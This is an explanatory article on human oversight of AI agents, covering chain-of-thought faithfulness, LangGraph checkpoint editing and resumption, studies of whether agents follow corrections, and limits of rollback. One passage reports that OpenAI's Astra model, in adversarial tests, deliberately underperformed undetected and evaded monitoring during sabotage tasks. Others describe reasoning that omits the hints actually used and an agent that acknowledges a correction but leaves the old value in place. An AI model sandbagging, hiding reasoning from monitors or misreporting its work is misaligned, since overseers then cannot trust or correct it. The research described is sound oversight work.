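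A fresh observation avoids this problem by checking the external state directly, for example by opening the cart, running the tests or measuring the connection speed. Wang and colleagues recommend checking progress reports against independent state wherever it exists. But somebody has to write such checks for each kind of task, and a check covers only the facts it queries. The result may also be out of date by the time the task resumes. If the overseer asks the agent to look again and describe what it finds, the answer is another report by the agent.

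### What stays hidden behind the full text

An overseer who can read every stored word still can't see the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. These usually aren't part of the data context, because the next call to the model recomputes them from the text. The overseer can therefore see all the stored data and still not understand the reason for the next action. In one example, Zavattari and colleagues' probes found activations indicating that a request was clear even as the model asked for clarification.

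Models may do more of their computation outside the text in future. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says safety experts were alarmed by Astra's reported use of looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps become completely opaque to humans.

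Providers also withhold some of the reasoning that models do write. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 11.5% contained any recorded thinking, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that it was a summary instead of the original text. GPT-5.5 exposes no reasoning at all, so Wang and colleagues couldn't confirm whether turning on its thinking mode had any effect. If a provider stores hidden reasoning and feeds it back to the model on the next call, the overseer's view is incomplete even when the screen shows the whole conversation, because the data context includes text that the overseer can neither read nor correct.

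The recorded results of remote tools can be stale or missing, which leaves another gap in what the overseer can see. If a payment request timed out, the record shows that no answer arrived, but the payment may still have gone through. The overseer can find out only by checking with the payment service.

### Written reasoning and the next action

Even when the overseer can see the model's reasoning, it may not accurately explain the pending action. Researchers call written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, *faithful* to the extent that it matches the process that produced the model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering are generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely so.

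A common test puts a hint in the prompt and checks whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites work by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which models mentioned the hints they used in fewer than 20% of cases. An overseer reading such reasoning would see a plausible argument that omits the hint that decided the answer. The same may happen with plans and with the reasons an agent gives for using a tool, which *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns can be justifications after the fact.

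The content of an agent's written reasoning can affect its actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) held the history fixed and varied the reasoning that preceded a command, in tasks where the agent had to track a changing state. With its own reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B committed violations in 6% of attempts, down from 49% without it. Filler text of the same length didn't reproduce the benefit, and an accurate table of the current state only reduced violations to 32%. These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because reasoning can influence an action while omitting something else that also influenced it.

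*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in simulated social interactions generally carried out the decisions they stated, but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied tenfold depending on whether the researchers inferred the decision from free text or had the agent mark it explicitly. Reading the pending action and its arguments is therefore more reliable for an overseer than predicting the action from the agent's reasoning.

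It is uncertain how often this misleads people in practice. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) estimated that 10% of the time, an agent's reasoning was wrong about why it did something. This estimate is an impression, and it can only include errors the developer noticed. There is also no single rate, because faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, as *Lie to Me* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work. The review separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can detect what matters from the reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

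Monitorability can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes evaded monitoring during sabotage tasks. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial".

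OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from adversarial tests and that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. That is reassuring if the flags were based on the agents' actions. But to the extent that they were based on the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought reveals less would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI says the results underline the need for alignment audits that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

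## How saved data are edited and the task resumed

An overseer who finds a wrong value has to correct it in the record that the next step will read. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, is a good example because its developer, LangChain, documents the whole cycle of saving, stopping, reading, editing and resuming.

### The cycle in LangGraph

In LangGraph, a developer writes an agent as a graph. Each *node* is a step, such as a call to a language model or a tool, and the connections between nodes determine what runs next. The nodes share a set of named fields called the *state*, which each node reads and updates. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, a component called a checkpointer saves the state under the task's ID after every round of nodes. A task with two nodes in sequence produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node.

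A node stops for a human by calling a function named interrupt and passing it whatever the human needs to see, such as a draft or a question. The call ends the node partway through. LangGraph saves the state, sends the question to the program that started the task, and waits indefinitely. The overseer's screen can then load the state, including the value of every field, the node due to run next and the unanswered question.

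The overseer can now answer by sending a reply, which resumes the task and becomes the result of the interrupt call. To edit, the overseer uses a separate function, update_state, which can change any field.

Editing and resuming a paused task both require a saved checkpoint. The interrupted node has ended, and the process that ran it may have shut down by the time somebody responds, so the checkpoint is all the overseer can read and all the task can continue from. LangChain recommends keeping checkpoints in a database for real use, since those in memory are lost when the process ends. In its fastest mode, LangGraph saves only when a run ends or stops for a human, which is enough for the human to answer the question but leaves no earlier checkpoints from that run to go back to.

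### What an update does to the state

An update replaces a field's old value unless the field has a *reducer*, a rule for combining new values with old ones. In one of LangChain's examples, a text field, foo, has no reducer, and a list, bar, has one that joins lists. After the run, foo contains "b" and bar contains "a" and "b". If an overseer sends "c" for foo, it replaces "b". But if the overseer wants bar to contain "a" and "c" and sends that list, LangGraph adds it to the end of the old one, and bar becomes "a", "b", "a", "c".

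Edits to message histories can go wrong in a similar way. LangChain's *add_messages* describes a function that merges message histories by adding each new message, unless its ID matches that of an existing message, which it then replaces. An overseer who rewrites a message but omits its original ID therefore leaves the agent with both versions. Deleting a message requires a special removal message, and LangChain's *addMessages*, the JavaScript reference, includes one that discards the entire history.

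LangGraph also treats each update as the output of a node, so the task resumes with whatever follows that node. It normally infers the node from the task's history, but the overseer can name another. LangChain's *Use time-travel* mentions naming a later node as a way to skip steps. The graph then behaves as if that node had already run, so any safety check among the skipped steps would not run.

### Which steps run again

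A resumed node starts again from its first line, not from the line where it stopped. Suppose a node creates a purchase request in a supplier's system and then asks the overseer to approve it. When the overseer replies, the node runs again and creates a second request. If the node asked three questions, there would be four requests, one from the original run and one after each reply.

LangChain therefore tells developers to put such effects after the interrupt, put them in a separate node, or make them *idempotent*, meaning that repeating them changes nothing further. Even an effect placed after the interrupt can happen twice if the node carries it out, fails before finishing and then runs again.

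Restarting a node can also undermine a review, even if the node changes nothing outside the task. If a node has a language model draft an email and then interrupts to show the draft to the overseer, the overseer's approval restarts the node. The model then writes the email again, and the new draft may differ from the approved one. Drafting in one node and reviewing in the next avoids this, because LangGraph saves the draft before the review begins.

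*Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) turned this ordering into a general rule. The team's platform, Agent for Science, runs research projects that last tens of hours with a human only occasionally present. Whenever it has to wait with no time limit, it saves the conversation and a checkpoint of the working files before it announces the pause. An overseer's answer therefore can't refer to work that was never saved.

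The platform also checks that an answer belongs to the current question. It computes an identifier from the decision and the choices offered, so if the choices change while the overseer is thinking, it rejects an answer to the old ones. LangGraph matches replies to the questions within a node by their order, so if the code skips a question on the second run, it can attach a reply to the wrong question.

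Before Agent for Science submits a job to an outside system, it records its intention to do so, and afterwards it records the receipt. If it can't save the receipt, it reports that the job has been submitted and should not be submitted again. The purchase request lacked this protection. The paper describes the design but includes no benchmark, so it doesn't measure how often these rules prevent mistakes.

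### A wrong price in an order

The following example is invented. An agent has to order 12 units of a part and may spend up to 5,000. Its graph has five nodes:

- read_price gets the unit price from the supplier's page.
- compute_total multiplies the price by the quantity.
- draft_order has a language model write the order, using the message history.
- check_limit interrupts if the total is above the limit.
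- send_order sends the order.

The first two nodes also add their results to the message history. The task stops at check_limit because the total, 12 × 900 = 10,800, is over the limit. The overseer looks at the supplier's page, sees that the agent read a price of 90 as 900, and corrects the price field. The right total is 12 × 90 = 1,080, well within the limit. But the total field still contains 10,800, the messages still contain both old figures, and the pending action is still the drafted order for 10,800. What happens next depends on where the overseer makes the correction.

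| Where the overseer corrects the price | What runs next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint, default attribution (draft_order, the last node to finish) | check_limit | The total is still 10,800, so the task stops again |
| Latest checkpoint, attributed to check_limit | send_order | The old order for 10,800 goes out unchecked |
| Latest checkpoint, attributed to read_price | compute_total, then the rest | The total becomes 1,080, but the model drafts the order from a history containing both totals |
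| Checkpoint saved just after read_price | compute_total, then the rest | The total becomes 1,080 and the history never mentions 10,800, though the message giving the price as 900 still needs replacing |

Camunda's operator edited the live record of the halted order. In LangGraph, by contrast, every call to update_state creates a new checkpoint and leaves the original unchanged, according to LangChain. All four rows are therefore forks in the sense used here, and the practical difference between them is how far back the fork begins.

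Editing the latest checkpoint keeps all the work done since the mistake. It is quick when little depended on the wrong value, but the overseer has to find everything that depended on it. Forking from an earlier checkpoint makes the software redo the dependent steps, but discards any good work among them. It also repeats model calls and requests to other systems. These may return different results, as LangChain warns, so if the fork turns out better than the original run, the edit isn't necessarily the reason.

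An overseer can fork only where a checkpoint exists. If read_price and compute_total were part of a smaller graph inside a single node, LangGraph wouldn't let the overseer start between them by default. Both would have to run again, and read_price might misread the price a second time.

### Conditions for a sound edit

An edit is sound if the task can continue from the edited record as though the error had never been there. The example of the order suggests four conditions for this. The first, and the easiest to automate, is that the new value has a valid type. LangGraph can enforce this condition for replies to an interrupt. According to LangChain, if the developer attaches a typed schema, LangGraph rejects a reply that doesn't fit and lets the overseer try again. If the developer instead attaches a plain JSON Schema, a common format for describing data, the overseer may see the same kind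 of form, but LangGraph doesn't check the reply against it. A value of the right type can still be wrong, since 90 and 900 are both valid numbers.

Every value that depends on the edited one also has to be computed again. With quantity $q = 12$ and corrected price $p' = 90$, the stored total $t$ no longer satisfies the formula that produced it:

$$t = 10{,}800 \neq q\,p' = 1{,}080$$

The same applies to anything computed from $t$, and to anything computed from those results in turn. A spreadsheet tracks these dependencies and updates the cells automatically, but in an agent's record, many dependencies exist only in prose. If the agent has written that the part is too expensive, nothing links that sentence to the price field.

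The overseer also has to deal with contradictory copies of a figure, even if no formula uses them, because the model reads them. They can replace an old message, delete it, or leave it and add an explicit correction. Replacing it gives the cleanest record. Deleting it may leave later messages referring to something that is no longer there. Adding a correction leaves both figures in place, and the model may use either.

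The agent should also choose its pending action afresh, because the wrong price may have influenced the choice itself as well as the figures in it. Suppose the agent had responded to the limit by cutting the order to 5 units, for 5 × 900 = 4,500, and then paused for routine approval. Correcting only the price and total would produce a consistent order for 5 units at a total of 450, when the job was to buy 12. LangChain similarly advises that when an action needs approval in an outside system, a changed request should become a new job rather than a rewrite of the one already submitted. A system called TaskVM rejects outdated actions automatically.

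An edit can meet all four conditions and still be wrong, because the conditions concern only the saved record. If the supplier raises the price to 95 during a long pause, a recorded price of 90 is valid and consistent but out of date. LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long interrupt, before taking any action that depends on them.

### Other kinds of edit

Correcting a value is one of five kinds of edit, and each can leave something different behind.

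| Edit | Example in the order | What the overseer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a value | Change the price from 900 to 90 | Everything computed from the old value |
| Adding or deleting a message | Add "The price is 90, not 900" | Messages that contradict the new one or refer to a deleted one |
| Changing the plan | Compare two suppliers before ordering | Whether later steps still get the inputs they need |
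| Changing the pending action | Rewrite the drafted order | Whether the error is still in the record for the next action to use |
| Changing the goal or limits | Buy 20 units, or raise the limit to 11,000 | Work done for the old goal, and what else the new limit allows |

Changing the pending action is often the most convenient option, since the interface can show the proposed call and its arguments. In one of LangChain's code examples, a tool pauses before booking a hotel, and the human can accept the call or change the hotel's name. If the human changes it, the tool books the new hotel, but the code doesn't rewrite the model's original request. The history then contradicts itself, with a call for one hotel and a confirmation from another.

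A user can change a paused task's goal with a single message. In an IBM tutorial, the user asks an agent for patents on self-driving cars and, while the agent is paused, updates its state with a message asking for patents on quantum computing instead.

Changing a limit calls for more caution. Raising the limit to 11,000 would also have let the order go through, but at ten times the right price, and the higher limit would have applied to any later purchases in the same task. Systems also differ in when a changed limit takes effect. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a system in which changes to an agent's authority apply immediately and a resumed run takes its instructions and tools from the current settings, not the saved ones. If someone tightens the rules while a task is paused, the task therefore resumes under the tighter rules.

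### Changing a plan by hand or by description

An overseer can rewrite the steps of a plan directly or describe the change and have a model rewrite them. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using AMBIPOM, a prototype that displays a plan as a graph of subtasks, each assigned to an agent for code, math, search or common sense. The 13 participants were volunteers from one industry research lab who all used language models at least daily.

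Each participant repaired eight plans that could contain errors and used them to answer questions, such as the profit on a renovated house or the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. For four tasks, they used a basic version of AMBIPOM that let them give written feedback on the whole plan and edit the graph manually. For the other four, they could also give feedback on a selected part of the plan, and merge or split steps manually or with a model's help. About half the participants started with each version.

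Written feedback took less mental effort in both versions, while direct editing matched participants' intentions better. All the ratings are averages on seven-point scales.

| | Mental effort, text | Mental effort, direct editing | Matched intention, text | Matched intention, direct editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Full version | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

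These ratings show how the methods felt to use, not which produced better plans. Manual edits unsurprisingly match the user's intention, since the software applies them exactly as given, even when that intention is mistaken.

The extra tools didn't improve the results. Participants answered 71% of questions correctly with the basic version and 63% with the full one, a difference of four tasks out of 52. Plan quality was also slightly lower with the full version (2.81 out of 3, compared with 2.90). The study had too few participants for this to be evidence that the tools did harm, but the results don't support the researchers' prediction that they would help.

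Most participants made broad changes by text and then repaired details by hand. One compared having the model redo the whole plan to rolling dice and worried it would "blow up" the plan.

He and colleagues also tested the model's editing separately. They damaged 200 correct plans to create 1,150 repair problems and gave a model a written instruction describing each repair. For every type of repair, when the model rewrote the whole plan, it left an average of at least 97% of the steps outside the repair unchanged. The participant's worry therefore seems exaggerated, at least when the instruction is precise.

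Confining the model to the affected part of the plan was riskier than letting it rewrite the whole plan. On the math problems, the repaired plan gave the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, 66% when it saw the whole plan but rewrote only the selected part, and 55% when it saw and rewrote only that part. The gap was especially wide when the repair required a new step, with 86% correct when the model rewrote the whole plan and 13% when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. A new step has to connect to the steps around it, so a change that looks right locally can still break the plan, as when correcting the price alone left the order wrong. The prototype used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may handle local repairs better.

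The researchers concluded that the better editing tools had moved the work from writing changes to checking them. They also observed that participants checked intermediate results carefully at first but began to accept plausible answers without checking as they tired. None of these plans could spend money or send anything, so a missed error could only lead to a wrong answer.

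## Whether an agent acts on the edited data

In the hypothetical order for 12 parts, once the price is corrected from 900 to 90, compute_total returns 1,080 every time because it is ordinary code. The language model in draft_order may still use the old price, because it reads the whole message history, including the earlier text that gives the price as 900.

The edit does reach the model, because a model computes its next words only from the text in front of it. *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes software that uses this to rewrite a model's reasoning while the model is still writing it. The software caches earlier calculations to save time, but after an edit it rebuilds the cache from the first changed word. The model then continues as if the edited text had been there from the start.

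But the text after the edited passage usually stays as it was. *PatchKV* (2026), a paper on making that rebuilding more efficient, points out that when software replaces an outdated tool result or a failed plan, the later text it keeps was based on the history before the edit. That text may contain conclusions that depend on the old value.

### Old conclusions and corrected facts

*Computation, Not Memory* tested how much those conclusions matter. An agent had to archive unlocked log files without ever moving a locked one. Some events reported that a file's lock had changed without giving the new setting, so the agent had to work it out from the history. The researchers selected 75 histories in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then added an event that locked it. When Qwen3-8B chose its action without reasoning first, it moved the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases,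 compared with 10 when its old notes were removed.

Letting the model reason before acting, with the notes still there, reduced the errors from 31 to 21. In a repeat of that test, labeling each event with its position in the history, so that the model could tell new events from old ones, reduced the errors from 26 to 13. An overseer's correction would normally state the new value outright, which should make it easier to follow than these events.

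In another experiment, closer to an actual edit, the researchers took the reasoning a model had written before an action and changed only the statements about whether the file was locked. This changed the model's decision about whether to move the file in only one case. When they instead swapped in reasoning written for the opposite situation, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used its own reasoning. So correcting a fact may achieve very little if the old conclusion remains below it. The overseer should also delete the reasoning that depended on the fact, or have the agent reason again. Both models tested were small and the file system held four files, so the counts are weak evidence about larger agents, but the advice takes almost no effort to follow.

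### Steering a team of agents by hand

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, observed people trying to make edits that had the intended effect. Their tool, AGDebugger, runs teams of agents that cooperate by exchanging messages. The study used a team called Magentic-One, in which an agent called the Orchestrator plans and instructs four others, including the Web Surfer, which operates a browser.

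AGDebugger saves each agent's state before the agent processes a new message. When a user edits an old message, the tool restores all the agents to their states from just before that message, opens a new session and puts the edited message back in the queue. The original session stays available for comparison. The restoration is only approximate. The Web Surfer agent's checkpoint, for example, includes the page address and scroll position, but not the scripts running on the page or the data on the website's servers. The researchers call this "good enough", since the agent will look at the page again before it continues.

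They used two questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, that the team consistently got wrong. One asked how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The other asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The failed runs contained 71 and 90 messages.

Six participants looked for the errors in both runs, with 15 minutes for each. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version that couldn't reset the agents for the other. With AGDebugger, they spent about 10 minutes reading before they tried an edit. Five of the six preferred AGDebugger, mainly because they could edit and reset messages, but participants described the errors equally well with either version.

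*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a later debugger that did better on diagnosis. It displays a coding agent's run as a conversation, with breakpoints and editable prompts and tool calls. Twelve participants were given either raw logs or this tool, and the success rate for finding bugs in the agent's program was 17% with the logs and 60% with the tool. These figures measure whether people found the bugs, and the AGDebugger study suggests that getting agents to act on a repair is a separate difficulty.

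In the second part of that study, eight new participants each received one failed run, a list of the errors the first group had found, and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen added more specific instructions, such as telling the Web Surfer to sort the table by walks and report the first row. Five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan.

Only two of the eight participants got the right answer. Both had edited messages near the beginning of the conversation. One told the agents to look for the answer with code instead of on the web, and the other simplified the plan so that the agents sorted the table first. Participants who edited later messages often couldn't tell whether their changes had any effect. After several attempts, one of them added "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE" to an instruction.

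Epperson and colleagues suggest that the model may give more weight to the earlier conversation than to a message changed late on. This fits how AGDebugger works, because the fork discards everything after the edited message. Only earlier messages can then outweigh the edit, and an early message has few before it. But two successes are too few to establish a pattern, and both edits also gave the agents an easier way to find the answer.

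Some edits failed simply because the agent couldn't carry them out. Participants told the Web Surfer to visit three websites before replying, but it could carry out only one action per instruction. The message box showed no warning of this limit, whereas a conventional program would have rejected input it couldn't handle.

The study is small and dated. It used two similar web questions, and 30 minutes may have been too short for people new to the tool. The best team on the GAIA leaderboard at the time scored around 35%, so today's agents would probably need less help with such questions and might follow edits more reliably. The success rate of two in eight is therefore weak evidence about current systems. Participants' uncertainty about whether an edit had worked is more likely to persist, because it comes from randomness in the agents' replies as well as from their mistakes.

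### Corrections in the middle of reasoning

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, isolated the effect of a late correction by removing the tools and the other agents. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning on a single problem, inserted a correction and let it continue:

$$M(q,\; r_{:X},\; u) \mapsto (r'_{X:},\; a')$$

Here $M$ is the model, $q$ the problem, $r_{:X}$ the reasoning written up to the cut point $X$, and $u$ the update. The model then writes the rest of its reasoning, $r'_{X:}$, and an answer, $a'$. The cut points ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 of the length of the model's uninterrupted reasoning.

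The problems came from three sets of math questions and one set of programming tasks. For the math, the researchers changed a condition in each problem, such as the value of a variable, and used the update to change it back. For the programming, an update might add a constraint or alter the range of a variable. The researchers checked that a model would get the wrong answer if it ignored any of the updates. The main results cover Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, and the appendix adds larger models and models from other families.

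Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. The researchers attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates, at the 0.3 cut point, to *self-doubt*, in which the model treats the update as possibly wrong and goes back to the original problem. In one programming task, the update changed the range of a jury's scores from 0–y to 1–y. The model reread the problem, which still gave the old range, and began weighing the two ranges against each other, even though its system prompt had told it to expect and use updates from the user.

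The 80% figure relies on another model, GPT-5, to sort the errors, and the researchers checked its labels only informally. Self-doubt was more common in math than in programming, and it was very rare in GPT-OSS.

As a remedy, they added a few sentences after the update in the model's voice, saying roughly that it had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This *prompt guidance* eliminated the problem on the two easier math sets. It narrowed the gap on AIME, a set of competition problems, and on the programming tasks, where Qwen3 in particular remained fragile. A reworded version worked about as well. Putting the update in a new user message worked slightly less well than putting it inside the model's reasoning.

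Prompt guidance works by telling the model that it has checked something it hasn't. All the updates in the study were correct, so the guidance suppressed only misplaced doubts. If an overseer entered 990 instead of 99, it would be useful for the model to question the correction, but the same guidance would probably stop it from doing so.

Wu and colleagues left the wrong condition in the problem and added the correction later. An overseer with full editing rights could instead correct the condition in the problem and delete the reasoning based on the wrong one. That means starting again, which the researchers regard as wasteful. With prompt guidance, continuing usually took less total reasoning than restarting. On the programming tasks, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of the reasoning it used without an interruption. An overseer who cares more about a correct result than about using less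 reasoning may still prefer to restart, particularly if the mistake came early.

The test used single problems and no tools, and the models were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Commercial services don't let outsiders interrupt a model's reasoning and insert text, so the researchers could only approximate the test on one proprietary model. Overseers also usually edit an agent's data between steps, after it has finished one stretch of reasoning and before it begins the next. Doubts like those in the jury example could arise then too, but the 60% figure doesn't measure how often.

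### Corrections during longer tasks

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test for agents that act over many steps. The researchers gave an agent 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or managing an online shop, each with a request that was incomplete, wrong or overloaded with details. At 60% of the length of an uninterrupted run, a user message supplied what was missing, corrected the mistake or withdrew the extra details.

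When the original request was wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 54% of the tasks after receiving the correction and about 2% without it. With the correction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 41% and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 37%. The correction clearly had an effect, but the remaining failures aren't all cases of an agent ignoring it, because an agent would fail some of these tasks even with the right request from the start. The comparison runs used the wrong request, so they don't measure how often that happens.

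An agent can acknowledge a correction and still not act on it. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university and had already filled in a starting point when the user wrote that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old address in the "From" field and reported the times for the old route. In a successful run, it changed the field and had the site recompute the route before answering. An overseer who saw the acknowledgment in the failed run's transcript could easily conclude that the correction had worked. Checking the agent's action, in this case the address in the form, is safer than relying on its acknowledgment, and the same applies to an agent's written reasoning generally.

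If agents lose track of corrections, repeating them might help. Mehta and Datta (2026) tested something similar with plans in *Plans Fade Fast*. They had agents write a plan near the start of a task in ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects. They then replayed the same actions with and without the exchange that produced the plan, and compared the model's internal activations on a measure where 0 means they point in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second.

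This doesn't show that the model forgot the plan. The replayed history contained actions and thoughts that followed from the plan, so both versions included some of the plan's content. The two histories also differed in length, and length alone can affect activations. In an exploratory test on Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead of shrinking.

On 30 tasks, Mehta and Datta compared a control version of the agent with two versions that had the plan text inserted again, either when a probe of the activations triggered it or throughout. The number of tasks solved differed by at most one among the three versions. Pinning the plan also didn't help when the software deleted old messages to save space. Agents solved the task in 56.7% of runs with the full history, 22.0% with only the system prompt and four recent messages, and 20.7% with those plus the plan. The researchers no longer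 have the results for individual tasks, so they give no margins of error, but the plan clearly didn't make up for the rest of the history.

They repeated the agent's own plan, which contained nothing new. A corrected plan gives the agent new information and might do more. Still, the null result is a reason to doubt that an overseer can fix a task by rewriting the plan and reminding the agent of it while the tool results and recent messages still support the old plan. This doubt applies to plans that a model merely reads. In a workflow engine, the process diagram determines which step runs next, so editing the diagram changes which steps run.

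### Edits chosen by software

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, adapted AGDebugger to work without a person so they could test far more edits. DoVer splits a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model guesses where the attempt went wrong and rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point. The agents then continue from the checkpoint, three times for each edit. Most tests used Magentic-One with GPT-4o, but the math problems used a different team of agents.

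| Tasks | Edits tested | Edited runs that succeeded | Edits with an inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (math) | 198 | 49.0% | not classified |

Ma and colleagues counted an edit as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded. They counted the diagnosis behind it as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs and made little or no progress. Most of the remaining edits were inconclusive, and the researchers say they often saw agents fail to follow the new instruction. In those cases, one can't tell from the failure whether the overseer, here a program, had found the right fault.

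In one inconclusive case, the edit told the Web Surfer to jump to the bottom of an article, where it would find the link it needed. The Web Surfer had no way of doing that, so it scrolled down one page and stopped. An overseer could not have solved this by rewording the instruction. After the researchers gave the Web Surfer a tool for scrolling to the bottom and fixed its handling of PDFs, edits of the same kind solved this case and two others. In a refuted case, by contrast, the agents followed the edit exactly, but it told them to open a file they had already opened.

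DoVer also offers some evidence for editing early. For comparison, Ma and colleagues left the failed run unchanged, added feedback on the final answer at the end and let the agents work for another round. This rescued none of 26 failed GAIA tasks. The same language model that powered the agents wrote the feedback, so some of it was probably wrong, but the same was true of DoVer's edits. The researchers attribute the failure to the long, noisy stretch between the original mistake and the final answer.

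### Testing an edit with repeated runs

A successful run after an edit doesn't prove that the edit worked, since a task that failed once may succeed on a second attempt with no edit. DoVer's success rates count every edited run that succeeded, including any that would have succeeded without the edit. The problem is probably greatest for the math questions. The agents failed only 214 of 2,400 on the first attempt, and some of those failures may well have been bad luck that any rerun would have fixed.

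Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times. For a fair comparison, the overseer should run the unedited checkpoint equally often, with the same model, settings and time limit. It's best to alternate between the two versions, since a website might change during the test. The overseer should also decide beforehand what counts as success, and record separately whether the agent acted on the edit and whether the task succeeded.

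Suppose that 2 of 10 unedited runs succeed and 7 of 10 edited ones do. These numbers are invented. The edit looks very effective, but with so few runs, chance could produce a similar gap. Fisher's exact test calculates how often. It takes the total of 9 successes in 20 runs as given and asks how frequently a random division of the runs into two groups of 10 would be at least this uneven. That means 0, 1 or 2 successes in one of the groups:

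$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{0}\binom{10}{9} + \binom{10}{1}\binom{10}{8} + \binom{10}{2}\binom{10}{7}}{\binom{20}{9}} = 2 \times \frac{10 + 450 + 5{,}400}{167{,}960} \approx 0.07$$

If the edit made no difference, a gap this large would still appear about 7% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. The edit is still probably worth using, particularly if it takes little effort and there was good reason to expect it to help. With twice as many runs and the same proportions (4 of 20 against 14 of 20), $p$ falls to about 0.004.

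A single rerun is far weaker evidence. If unedited runs succeed 20% of the time, a useless edit will appear to work one time in five. An overseer who tries five useless edits, running each once, has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success ($1 - 0.8^5$). Several participants in the AGDebugger study made five edits. At the same base rate, about 10% of useless edits would pass even DoVer's rule of two successes in three. A single rerun can also lead an overseer to dismiss a useful edit, since an edit that raises the success rate to 70% still fails in 30% of single reruns.

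Twenty full runs are practical for a benchmark question, but not for testing a corrected price in a live task, where each run would place an order. The overseer can instead have the agent choose its next action repeatedly without carrying it out. For the invented order, the overseer would run draft_order ten times from the edited checkpoint and count the drafts for 12 units at 1,080. Unedited runs are mostly unnecessary here, because a model that has only seen a price of 900 is very unlikely to produce 1,080.

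Ten correct drafts in a row would not guarantee that the eleventh is correct. If the model got the figure wrong a quarter of the time, it would get all ten right in about 6% of tests of ten drafts. The overseer should therefore approve one saved draft and send exactly that one.

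## What an edit cannot undo outside the task

The agent can safely draft the invented order for 12 parts ten times over because it hasn't sent anything yet. If it had already sent the order for 10,800 when a later step stopped the task, the supplier would still have that order no matter how thoroughly the overseer corrected the saved record.

Pausing a task prevents its next step but doesn't stop anything outside it. Messages already sent can't be unsent, a request the agent sent just before the pause may still go through, and colleagues keep changing the calendars and documents that the task read earlier. In *The Transaction Concept*, an early paper on databases, Gray (1981) illustrated the problem with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the labyrinth, killed the Minotaur and followed the string back out. The string served as a log that let him retrace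 his path, but it could not undo the killing.

### Going back to a checkpoint

Restoring a checkpoint of an agent's conversation does not change anything outside the conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing turns from the prompt does not undo a file write or an outbound request. Some systems therefore save the agent's environment too. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes one that restores the agent's context and environment together, and keeps information from the abandoned attempt for the agent to use in the next one. This can work for files and processes on a machine the system controls. AGDebugger, by contrast, restored a web page only approximately, without the data on the website's servers.

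*Can You Undo It?* (2026) warns that restoring a saved copy of a shared file can erase a colleague's later work, so the overseer should first check whether anyone else has changed the file since the copy was saved.

If the server that runs the model doesn't rebuild its cache after a rollback, it can also keep calculations from the abandoned attempt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that such calculations changed a decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case.

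### Actions still in progress

If the agent's order times out, the record doesn't show whether it went through. An error reply doesn't show this either, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts retrying blindly, which creates a second order if the first went through, with the safer option of recording the outcome as unknown until the supplier's system shows whether the order exists.

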